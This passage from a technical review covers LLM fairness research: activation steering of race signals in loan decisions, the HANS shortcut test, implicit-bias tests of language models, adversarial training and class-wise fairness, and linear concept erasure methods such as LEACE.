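They also took the average difference from late layers, where steering had not worked, and added it at layer 24. With the difference from layer 46, a strength of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. This shows that the late-layer difference can still affect decisions when added at a layer that responds to it. It is weaker evidence that the signal becomes more potent in later layers, because the late-layer vectors are much longer, so the same strength setting changes the activations more.

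The placebo tests used pairs in which both names were associated with the same race. The average differences were much smaller, and steering with them reversed far fewer approvals, so an arbitrary change of name does not explain the main result. Length complicates this comparison too, because a shorter vector changes the activations less at the same steering strength. Steering with random directions of equal length, similar to the control in amnesic probing, would have shown how much of the effect was specific to race.

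The asymmetry did not take the same form in other models. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names, and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering disrupted the model so much that "approve" and "deny" together received less than half the probability, so there were no reliable reversals to count. Both models approved the two groups at similar rates without steering, and in both the internal difference grew through the layers.

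These models had been trained to follow instructions, which included training to avoid discriminatory answers, but they had not been adversarially debiased, so the results don't measure what adversarial debiasing leaves behind. Strong steering also doesn't show that the information normally affects decisions. At a strength of 40, steering adds 40 times the average difference between paired applications, and the change is about 40% as large as the representation itself. Without steering, the approval rates were practically equal. The experiment does show that the information can affect decisions under some conditions, and Tripathy and Buckmann also produced racial gaps in approvals by changing the prompt or lightly retraining the model.

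The hiring experiments in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* give better evidence that Gemma-3-12B ordinarily uses this information. The model had a racial gap in interview rates without any steering, and editing its internal race and gender directions removed most of that gap. The edit also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 73.2% to 69.5%, so it was not perfectly selective. The hiring bias favoured Black candidates, but steering mortgage applications towards Black-associated names led to denials, so the direction of the effect in one task may not predict its direction in another.

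## Do adversarial test sets show whether a bias is gone?

An adversarial test set can show that a model has stopped making the mistakes a shortcut causes, but not that its representation no longer encodes the shortcut. In one series of experiments, models that improved on such a test usually encoded the shortcut more clearly than before.

### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set for models that judge whether one sentence implies another. One pair is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the first does not imply it. A model that answers "implied" whenever the words match gets this pair wrong.

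That shortcut usually gives the right answer on ordinary training data. In MultiNLI, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs with complete word overlap that fit the rule and only 261 that broke it. Of those 261, 133 had a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, so a model could handle them with a different shortcut, based on negation.

HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer in half of them. The templates cover word overlap and two narrower versions of it, in which the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first or a complete clause within it. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, answered "implied" almost every time. On the half where that was wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while guessing would give 50%. BERT had 84% accuracy on MultiNLI but got every HANS pair wrong when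 the only change was swapping the subject and object. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, with 76% accuracy, but they did equally well on both halves.

Failing HANS in this lopsided way is good evidence that a model uses the shortcut, but passing it is weaker evidence that the model doesn't. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. BERT also improved on a separate set of sentences about comparisons, so it had learned more than the templates. But in another run they left out some templates, including the one for passive sentences that do imply the second sentence, and BERT got 0% on those. Every passive in the added examples had the answer "not implied", so BERT had probably replaced the original shortcut with a new one based on passives.

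### Three debiasing methods without an adversary

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested whether models that do better on HANS have also lost the shortcut internally. They trained BERT with three methods that use a second, weaker model to learn the shortcut. All three make the main model learn less from examples the weak model already gets right, in effect reweighting the training data. None of the methods uses an adversary that predicts an attribute from the representation, so the results help interpret a good test score but don't test adversarial debiasing.

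Debiased focal loss sets the weights directly. If *p*<sub>b</sub> is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label and *p*<sub>m</sub> the probability that the main model gives to it, the loss on one example is

$$-(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\,\log p_m$$

With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and a weight of 0.49 if that probability is 0.3. The second example therefore counts 49 times as much as the first.

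Product of experts multiplies the weak model's probability for each label by the main model's, rescales the products to add up to 1 and trains the main model on the result. Where the weak model is confident and right, the combined loss is low, so the main model learns little. Confidence regularisation trains a teacher model, then makes its predictions less confident on examples that the weak model gets right with high confidence. A new model learns from these softened predictions.

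The weak model also came in three kinds. The first used hand-made features such as word overlap, the second was a full-sized BERT trained on a small sample of the data, and the third was a much smaller BERT with too little capacity to learn much beyond shortcuts.

### Minimum description length and the compression score

After training each model, Mendelson and Belinkov froze it and trained a linear attacker to predict from the model's representation of a sentence pair whether the first sentence contained every word of the second. They balanced the data so that in half the pairs it did.

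An attacker's accuracy says little about how much data it needed to learn the property. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also used minimum description length, the message-length test that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues applied to tweets. For *K* possible labels sent in *S* blocks, the first of them *t*₁ labels long and sent without a classifier, the length in bits is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{representations})$$

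where θᵢ is the classifier trained on the first *i* blocks. A label that the classifier predicts with a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one that it predicts with 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. Compression is the length of the message without any classifier divided by this length:

$$C = \frac{n\log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

Here *n* is the number of labels. A compression of 1 means that the representation saves no bits. For a yes-or-no property, a compression of 3.2 means that each label takes 0.31 bits on average, and 4.9 means 0.20 bits.

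The table gives results for models trained on MultiNLI, averaged over five runs. "Hard HANS" is percent accuracy on the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. "Joint" means the weak and main models were trained together.

| Method and weak model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: hard HANS | Unbroken stretch: compression | Unbroken stretch: hard HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before task training | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
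| Ordinary task training | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Focal loss, hand-made features, joint | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Product of experts, hand-made features, joint | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Confidence regularisation, small sample | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Focal loss, small sample | 4.1 | 57.1 | 3.9 | 38.4 |
| Focal loss, small BERT | 4.8 | 75.3 | 4.6 | 45.9 |
| Focal loss, small BERT, joint | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |
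| Product of experts, small BERT | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Product of experts, small BERT, joint | 4.2 | 73.1 | 4.3 | 27.2 |

Every debiased model did better on the hard cases than the ordinary model, but the shortcut was also easier to extract from it. For word overlap, ordinary training on the task raised compression from 1.9 to 3.2, and debiasing raised it further, to as much as 4.9. Debiasing also raised accuracy on the hard cases from 38.9% to as much as 75.3%. The attacker's accuracy changed much less, from 88.8% to at most 93.6%.

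The link is weaker when the debiased models are compared with each other. Confidence regularisation had one of the highest compression scores for overlap but the lowest accuracy on the hard cases. Compression correlated positively with improvement on the test set in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76, but each correlation was calculated from only six to eight models. On SNLI, an older collection of sentence pairs, two debiased models encoded overlap less clearly than the ordinary model but still did better on HANS.

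The HANS scores are unstable too. The ordinary model's score of 38.9% had a standard deviation of 18.8 points across runs, so a single run could make a debiasing method look much better or worse than it is.

### Why a model might encode a shortcut in order to discount it

One explanation is that the model needs to detect the shortcut to determine when it is unreliable. Complete word overlap is still relevant to whether the first sentence implies the second, but the model also has to check who did what to whom. If it makes this check mainly when the words match, representing the match clearly would help. In the toy problem of Zhang and colleagues, the debiased model likewise used the protected variable to cancel out that variable's influence.

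Focal loss may also reverse a shortcut instead of removing it. Of the MultiNLI pairs with complete overlap that McCoy and colleagues counted, 2,158 (89%) fit the shortcut and 261 (11%) broke it. Suppose the weak model has learned exactly these proportions and there are only two labels. With γ = 1, the pairs that fit have a total weight of 2,158 × 0.11 and those that break it have a total weight of 261 × 0.89. These are about equal, so overlap no longer predicts the label. With γ = 2, the weighted data is 89% "not implied", so overlap predicts the opposite label, and the main model can again reduce its loss by encoding overlap.

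This calculation is consistent with another of Mendelson and Belinkov's results, that compression rose for both kinds of overlap when they raised γ from 1 to 4. The calculation doesn't prove that the models reversed the shortcut, since real weak models are not so well calibrated. But a model with a reversed shortcut would also score well on the hard half of HANS, where "not implied" is always correct. Accuracy on the other half would help distinguish the two explanations, because a reversed shortcut would lower it.

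Mendelson and Belinkov also checked whether debiasing had made the representations richer in general. They tested nine other properties of language, such as verb tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. On average, compression for these was about the same as after ordinary training, or slightly higher, so the large increase was fairly specific to the shortcut. They note that the increase isn't necessarily harmful, but conclude that less biased predictions are a poor sign of less biased representations.

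### An adversary against give-away words

An earlier study did use an adversary against a shortcut in SNLI, where a model that sees only the second sentence of each pair can predict the label with about 69% accuracy, twice the 34% it would get by always choosing the most common label. This works because the people who wrote the sentences left clues. When the second sentence contains "sleeping", for example, the label is "contradiction" 88% of the time. The flaw is specific to certain datasets, and the SICK dataset does not have it, according to *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020), which used several adversaries against the same shortcut.

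In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM encoder with gradient reversal, using an adversary trained to predict the task label from the second sentence's vector alone. The adversary did poorly and task accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6%, which would usually suggest that the method had worked. But a new classifier trained on the frozen encoder's vector for the second sentence did nearly as well as a model trained from the start to use only that sentence.

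Accuracy was 63.3% even when the encoder had random weights. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that much of the information comes from the pretrained word vectors, which adversarial training did not change.

A second method replaced the first sentence with a random one in some training pairs and reversed the gradient on those pairs. This penalises the encoder when the model gets the label right without useful information from the first sentence. At strong settings, a new classifier recovered less from this encoder than from the random encoder, so the second method removed more of the shortcut than the first, but it also lowered accuracy more. The version that did best in validation had 78.3% accuracy on the task. On SNLI-hard, a subset filtered to contain fewer clues, its accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 68.0% for ordinary training.

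A method that can remove more of the shortcut thus did worse on the test meant to reward its removal. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that SNLI-hard may still contain clues, or that the encoder may have lost useful information along with the shortcut. They favour the first explanation because one version of the method weakened the link between ten give-away words and predictions of "contradiction" by 43% to 88%. At a stronger setting, however, the link grew for seven of the ten words.

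### Test sets built by defeating a model

Researchers made SNLI-hard by adversarial filtering, which means running a model on existing examples and discarding the ones that are easy for it. In adversarial data collection, people write new examples while a model answers them, and researchers keep the ones it gets wrong. Both produce difficult tests, but the way the examples are selected affects what a score means.

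Filtering can reverse a shortcut. Suppose 100 sentence pairs have a negation word in the second sentence, and 80 of them are labeled "contradiction". A classifier that sees only the second sentence labels all 100 "contradiction", so the 20 it gets wrong form the hard subset. In that subset, no pair with a negation word is labeled "contradiction". A model that has learned the reverse rule would get all 20 right without reading the first sentence.

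Mendelson and Belinkov used a subset of MultiNLI chosen in this way to test for reliance on negation. Some debiased models did no better on it than the ordinary model, although attackers could extract negation more easily from every debiased model. This was the only combination with a negative correlation between compression and test performance (−0.26).

Choosing examples by one model's mistakes also puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each get 90% of 1,000 examples right and make their mistakes independently. If the 100 examples the first model gets wrong become the test set, it scores 0% and the second scores about 90%, although they are equally good. Retraining the first model from a different random start would also raise its score, because some of its mistakes were accidents of one training run. Someone who had applied a debiasing method between the two training runs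 could easily credit the method with the gain.

HANS avoids this second problem because its examples come from templates and don't depend on any model's answers. But it can only test for shortcuts that its designers thought of.

### Language models that pass direct tests

Tests of social bias in language models have the same limitation. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 standard tests and found almost no bias. GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time when the text did not contain enough information to answer a question, such as which of two people had not worked hard enough.

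They then tried an indirect test. A prompt lists words in random order, half from each of two categories, and the model has to write one of two group names next to each word. Each group is stereotypically linked to one of the categories. The score is the share of words labeled with the first group's name that fit the stereotype, plus the same share for the second group, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "girl" next to seven subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" next to seven others, five of them in science and mathematics, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

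Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They also asked the models to make decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a management workshop and who should lead one on weddings. A one-point rise in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 answered both tests in the same prompt, and the decisions closely resembled the word lists in the association test, so its first answer may partly have shaped its second. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may limit how well the result applies to real decisions.

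*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Alignment reduced the model's agreement with openly racist associations from 49.6% to 8.1%. On an indirect test, it raised the share of answers linking "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be unbiased. The strongest racial associations involved the words "black" and "white", which are also colours. With names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model's figure was 38.5%.

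Sun and colleagues argue that the aligned model treats the words as colours and therefore doesn't apply what it has learned about avoiding racism. When they inserted representations of "black" and "white" from a prompt about race into the smaller 8B model, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. As with word overlap, a clearer representation of the attribute went with less biased output. But if the model is treating the words as colours, some of the 91.4% may not be racial bias.

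### Follow-ups on newer models

The result can depend on whether a model reasons before it answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes. With reasoning switched on, the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.589 to 0.181. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.130, compared with 0.413 for GPT-4.1, though these are different models. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. Reasoning did not reduce associations between words unrelated to social groups, so it seems to have affected social stereotypes in particular. Apsel and Jones caution that the models may only have become better at this test.

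Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, adapted the question test that GPT-4 had passed. Instead of stating that someone is old or Muslim, the text mentions wrinkles or a prayer habit, and the correct answer is still that nobody can tell. The table shows how often models gave that answer and how far their other answers leaned towards the stereotype, on a scale where 0 is unbiased and 1 is the maximum:

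| Model | Declines, group named | Declines, group hinted at | Bias, group named | Bias, group hinted at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open models | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

When the hints were irrelevant, such as owning a blue pen, the open models declined at least 93% of the time, so the social content of the hints was what led them to guess. The bias was greatest for caste, at 0.60. Adding fairness instructions and five worked examples to the prompt lowered the open models' average bias to 0.06, but the bias for caste was still 0.23. The closed models, which Vedula and colleagues tested on a smaller sample, guessed more often when the group was only hinted at, but their guesses showed much less bias.

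These indirect tests measure only behaviour. A low score doesn't show that the association is absent from the representation, just as equal approval rates did not in the mortgage study. A high score also doesn't reveal a separate, hidden kind of bias. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the word test to 40 people, using Dutch street slang and names that suggested either a migration background or none. The participants averaged 0.84, and in 100 of 160 tests they sorted every word according to the stereotype. They had probably noticed the pattern and applied it deliberately.

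Oldenhof and colleagues therefore call the test indirect and do not assume that it measures an implicit attitude. They also asked seven language models directly who uses the slang. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet linked the slang to people with a migration background about as strongly as human participants did. Models with higher scores on the word test also tended to give more stereotypical direct ratings (correlation 0.58).

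## Does training on adversarially perturbed inputs reduce bias or add to it?

Perturbation training makes a model harder to fool with small changes to its input, but it usually widens the accuracy gaps between object classes and can make the model rely more on spurious features. Researchers know less about its effect on groups of people. In a 2026 experiment on census records, the training left the gap in selection rates between men and women almost unchanged.

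### The inner step and the outer step

Perturbation training alternates between two steps. The inner step searches for the small change to a training example that most raises the model's loss. The outer step then updates the model's weights to lower the loss on the changed example, which keeps its original label. For a model *f* with weights θ, an input *x*, its label *y* and a change δ no larger than ε, the objective is

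$$\min_{\theta}\; E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The usual method for the inner step is projected gradient descent. It takes several small steps in a direction that raises the loss and, whenever the total change exceeds ε, pulls it back within the limit.

Whether a change is small depends on how one measures it. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single number in the input, so every number can change by the full amount at once. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one number leaves less for the others. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, stores each picture as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The customary ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows every number to change by about 0.03. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows one number to change by 0.5, or all of them by about 0.009 each.

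Unlike adversarial debiasing, perturbation training has no protected attribute in its objective, so any effect on bias is a side effect.

### Cats, dogs and cars

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with and without perturbations, using the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Every class has the same number of pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures that the network got wrong in the two hardest and two easiest classes:

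| Class | Original pictures, ordinary training | Original pictures, perturbation training | Perturbed pictures, ordinary training | Perturbed pictures, perturbation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 100 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 100 | 66.4 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 100 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 100 | 34.3 |

On the original pictures, the gap between cats and cars grew from 9.5 points to 28.7. Cats also gained the least protection, since the network still got 82.7% of the perturbed cats wrong.

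However, the error rate for cats was about six times the rate for cars both before and after perturbation training, so the training might simply have made every class harder. Xu and colleagues addressed this objection with a simple model in which the gap between classes widens although average accuracy hardly changes.

In a one-dimensional version, two classes are equally common. The easy class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The cut-off with the fewest errors is −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one. If perturbations of up to 0.5 are allowed, the worst ones push every example towards the other class, so training has to separate classes with means of −1.5 and 1.5. The best cut-off then moves towards the hard class, to −0.08, because more of the tightly packed easy examples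 now lie near the boundary. On unperturbed inputs, this cut-off misclassifies 2.8% of the easy class and 14.9% of the hard one. The average error rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%, but the gap between the classes grows from 7.3 points to 12.1.

In this model the easy class benefits, but on CIFAR-10 even cars became harder to recognise. The observed gap therefore probably comes from both a general loss of accuracy and a shift in favour of the easy classes.

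*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that the gaps between classes already matter after ordinary training, though Xu and colleagues describe them as negligible. On CIFAR-10, the worst class was about 9 points below average after ordinary training and about 30 points below after perturbation training. Mostly the same classes did badly whatever the network or optimiser, which suggests that the data is the cause. Cats and dogs, for example, look alike, and networks mostly confuse them with each other.

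### Giving hard classes more weight

One remedy is to make errors on the hard classes count for more. After each pass through the data, Benz and colleagues raised a class's weight if its accuracy was below average and lowered it otherwise. This brought the worst class from about 30 points below average to about 10. But overall accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75% on original pictures and from 48.8% to 40.2% on perturbed ones. Accuracy on perturbed pictures of cats rose by only about 7 points, which means that much of the gap narrowed because the other classes got worse.

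Xu and colleagues combined reweighting with a larger perturbation limit for classes whose images were easy to push across the decision boundary. The worst class's error rate fell from 33.8% to 26.8% on original images and from 82.7% to 69.5% on perturbed ones. Average error rose from 15.5% to 17.0% on original images but fell on perturbed ones. Reweighting alone was less effective for robustness. When they raised only the weight on keeping deer away from the boundary, the network misclassified more of the original deer images.

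The figures from 2020 and 2021 are now mostly of historical interest. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, compared many later methods and added one that trains a small network to imitate a larger, already robust one. The large network's answers serve as soft labels, which spread some probability over the wrong classes. The method sharpens these labels for classes that are harder for the small network, which makes it learn those classes more intensively.

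The table shows the percent accuracy of a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. The perturbed images come from AutoAttack, a standard combination of several search methods.

| Training | Original pictures, average | Original pictures, worst class | Perturbed pictures, average | Perturbed pictures, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 86.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard perturbation training | 84.0 | 63.9 | 46.4 | 16.8 |
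| Reweighting and larger limits (Xu and colleagues) | 82.3 | 64.6 | 46.5 | 28.1 |
| Imitating a robust network, all classes alike | 82.9 | 66.3 | 51.3 | 25.5 |
| Imitating a robust network, sharper labels for hard classes | 83.0 | 68.1 | 50.3 | 31.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because both methods learn from a robust network. Adjusting the labels raised worst-class accuracy on perturbed pictures by 5.5 points and lowered average accuracy by one point, a much better tradeoff than reweighting achieved in 2020. But the worst class is still 19 points below average on perturbed pictures, and on original pictures it is 18 points below its level after ordinary training. The 2021 remedy also helped the worst class on original pictures less in this comparison than in the original paper.

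In *GF-Score* (April 2026), Shah, Visavadiya and Padala audited 22 publicly available robust models, many of them from 2019 to 2021. They scored each class by a perturbation size below which the prediction is guaranteed not to change. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs in the other four. They conclude that more robust models tend to have larger gaps between classes. This is true of the difference between the best and worst scores, but that difference can grow just because all the scores are higher. They also calculated a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average. It was generally lower for the models with the highest overall scores, so the more robust models were more equal in relative terms.

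### Why a robust model may want a spurious feature

Training on adversarially perturbed inputs can make a model rely more on shortcuts. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows this for a linear model that predicts a number from core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only correlate with the core ones. With unlimited data, ordinary training gives the spurious features no weight, but training on perturbed inputs can give them a good deal of weight.

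The reason lies in how far a perturbation can move the prediction. For a linear model with weights θ, the inner step has an exact solution:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(y-\langle x+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|y-\langle x,\theta\rangle|+\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

The worst perturbation therefore adds ε times ‖θ‖<sub>q</sub> to the size of the error, and training can reduce this penalty by changing the weights. Under an ℓ2 limit, ‖θ‖<sub>q</sub> is the ordinary length of the weight vector. Under an ℓ1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes, it is the largest absolute value of any weight. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

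Suppose one model puts a weight of 1 on a core feature, while another puts 0.5 on that feature and 0.5 on a spurious feature that usually has the same value. The table shows the error that the worst perturbation adds. In the last column, the spurious feature's values are three times as large, so a third of the weight on it has the same effect.

| Limit | Core feature only | Split between core and spurious | Split, spurious feature on a larger scale |
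|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ε | 0.50 ε | 0.50 ε |
| ℓ2 | ε | 0.71 ε | 0.53 ε |
| ℓ∞ | ε | ε | 0.67 ε |

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits, a perturbation of the split model's input has to divide its budget between the two features or leave one of them unchanged. Using the less exact spurious feature then helps if this protection outweighs the loss of precision. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the perturbation can change both features by the full amount, so splitting gives no protection unless the spurious feature has the larger scale. Similarly, in Kumar and colleagues' result about adversarial debiasing, a classifier gained a safety margin by mixing in a feature it did not need.

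Numerical experiments with two core and three spurious features matched this reasoning. As the limit on perturbations grew, training under ℓ1 and ℓ2 shifted more weight to the spurious features. Training under ℓ∞ did so only after Moayeri and colleagues scaled those features up. They then broke the correlation at test time by adding random noise to it. Loss consistently rose more for models that used all the features than for models restricted to the core ones, regardless of which had done better before.

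They also tested 20 image networks that other researchers had trained on perturbed ImageNet photographs, ten under ℓ2 limits and ten under ℓ∞. One test pastes objects onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class or from a random class. With random backgrounds, an ordinary ResNet50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while one trained under the largest ℓ2 limit lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models had a larger drop in percentage points than with ordinary training, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did, so the evidence for a general effect under ℓ∞ is weak. In some wider networks, ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which the theory doesn't explain.

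The 18.9% comes from a much less accurate model, which recognised 56% of ImageNet pictures compared with 76% for the ordinary network. Moayeri and colleagues therefore checked whether robust models are just worse at everything unfamiliar. On pictures with added blur or noise, which leave the link between object and background intact, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to accuracy on normal pictures. It fell by more than that on photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. This supports their explanation, although those photographs also show the objects from unusual angles.

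A final experiment suggests that a model can score higher on robustness by relying on a shortcut. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that the tint correlated with the class, then trained networks on them with standard training. The stronger the correlation, the better the networks did on perturbed test images, provided the test images had the same correlation.

### Gaps between groups of people

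Most research on "robust fairness" compares a model's performance across object classes, such as cats and cars. These classes are the answers the model is supposed to give, so a gap between them is different from a gap between women and men, since gender is not meant to affect the answer. A classifier could recognise every class equally well and still make more errors for one group of people.

Some studies measure how easily small changes to an input alter a model's output for different groups. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) examined networks that guess a person's age group from a photograph. In one collection of faces, every network tested tended to change its prediction after smaller alterations for Black people than for others. Those networks had ordinary training, so the gap exists before any training on perturbed inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of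 VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) reports a similar gap in networks that compress and reconstruct images. Changing a training setting made them more robust overall, but pictures of older women remained easier to disrupt.

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, measured the effect of perturbation training itself. Their models predicted high income from the Adult census records and were not given the person's sex. They perturbed six numerical fields, including age and weekly working hours. The last row for each model adds a fairness limit, explained below. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means the model predicted high income more often for men.

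| Model and training | Original records, balanced accuracy | Original records, gap | Perturbed records, balanced accuracy | Perturbed records, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 76.5% | 19.0 | 64.1% | 23.9 |
| Logistic regression, perturbation | 74.0% | 18.5 | 71.9% | 19.2 |
| Logistic regression, perturbation and fairness limit | 69.1% | 9.1 | 67.3% | 9.2 |
| Small network, ordinary | 78.3% | 18.6 | 62.8% | 24.2 |
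| Small network, perturbation | 77.5% | 18.3 | 74.2% | 18.9 |
| Small network, perturbation and fairness limit | 74.3% | 10.0 | 71.1% | 9.6 |

Perturbing the records widened the gap by about 5 points in the ordinary models. Perturbation training prevented almost all of that increase but barely changed the original gap.

Equality of opportunity may have got worse. The logistic regression recognised high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 12.2 points after ordinary training and by 17.3 after perturbation training. In the small network, this difference hardly changed. The increase is uncertain because each method had only three runs, with a spread of four to five points between them. It would fit the finding of Sooksatra and Rivas (2021), which Rivas and Frank cite, that perturbation training worsened a measure based on equalized odds on the same census data. The perturbations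 used in training were at most a third of the size of the largest ones in the test, so stronger training might have had a larger effect in either direction.

The fairness limit caps the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities of a high income, here at about 12 percentage points. Compared with perturbation training alone, it roughly halved the gap in selection rates and lowered balanced accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The gap narrowed mostly because the models predicted a high income for fewer men. In the logistic regression, the men's selection rate fell by 8.4 points and the women's rose by less than one. Among high earners, both models correctly predicted a high income slightly more often for women than for men, on average.

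With the strictest fairness limit, the logistic regression's selection gap on perturbed records shrank to 0.25 points. But its balanced accuracy was only 59%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the share of high earners it correctly identified was 19.9 points higher among women than among men. Rivas and Frank did not apply the fairness limit to an ordinarily trained model, so their results don't show whether perturbation training makes equal selection rates easier or harder to achieve.

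## Do other ways of erasing an attribute remove more?

Some do, when judged by how accurately an attacker can predict the attribute afterward. On biographies encoded with BERT, the best recent methods lower an attacker's accuracy on gender from about 99% to within a few points of what it would get by always guessing the larger group. Linear methods have a mathematical guarantee against linear attackers only, and neural networks often recover the attribute almost as well as before. When the attribute is correlated with the task, even a perfect eraser that keeps any task information leaves the attribute recoverable among people who share a task label.

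All these methods perform concept erasure on finished representations. They leave the encoder alone and change the vectors it produces.

### Equal averages

A representation is linearly guarded if no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy. With two groups, this is true exactly when the average vector is the same in both.

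If the two groups have the same average vector, any linear score has the same average in both groups. The average of a convex loss over spread-out scores is at least the loss at their average, so replacing every score with that average, which amounts to a constant guess, never raises the average loss in either group. If the average vectors differ, the covariance between the vector and the attribute is not zero. For a logistic model that starts from the best constant guess, the gradient with respect to the weights is minus this covariance, so a small enough gradient step gives a lower loss than the constant guess.

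The earlier four-point example, where the attribute was the product of two coordinates, is linearly guarded because both groups had the average (0, 0).

Three linear methods aim for this condition, and the hiring example shows how they differ. Half the candidates are men and half are women, and 60% of the men and 30% of the women are suitable. The encoder outputs two numbers for each candidate. The first is 1 for suitable candidates and −1 for unsuitable ones, and the second is 1 for men and −1 for women. The average output is (0.2, 1) for men and (−0.4, −1) for women.

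Iterative null-space projection (INLP) is the repeated deletion that Kumar and colleagues criticised for damaging task features. In this example, a max-margin classifier for gender relies on the second number, so INLP deletes it. Because women are suitable less often, the next classifier can still use the first number to predict gender, so INLP deletes that too and leaves nothing.

R-LACE searches for a preset number of directions whose deletion most increases the loss of the best linear classifier. This is a minimax game like adversarial debiasing, except that the adversary is linear and the only permitted change is to delete directions. If R-LACE deletes one direction here, the best choice is the one along which the two averages differ.

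LEACE needs no game and no repetition, because it has a formula. Let δ be the difference between the two group averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors. If Σ is invertible and the attribute has two values, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

The fraction differs by exactly 1 between the two group averages, so the subtraction moves the averages together by δ and makes them equal. Among all linear maps that do this, including those that also add a constant, LEACE changes the vectors least, as measured by expected squared distance.

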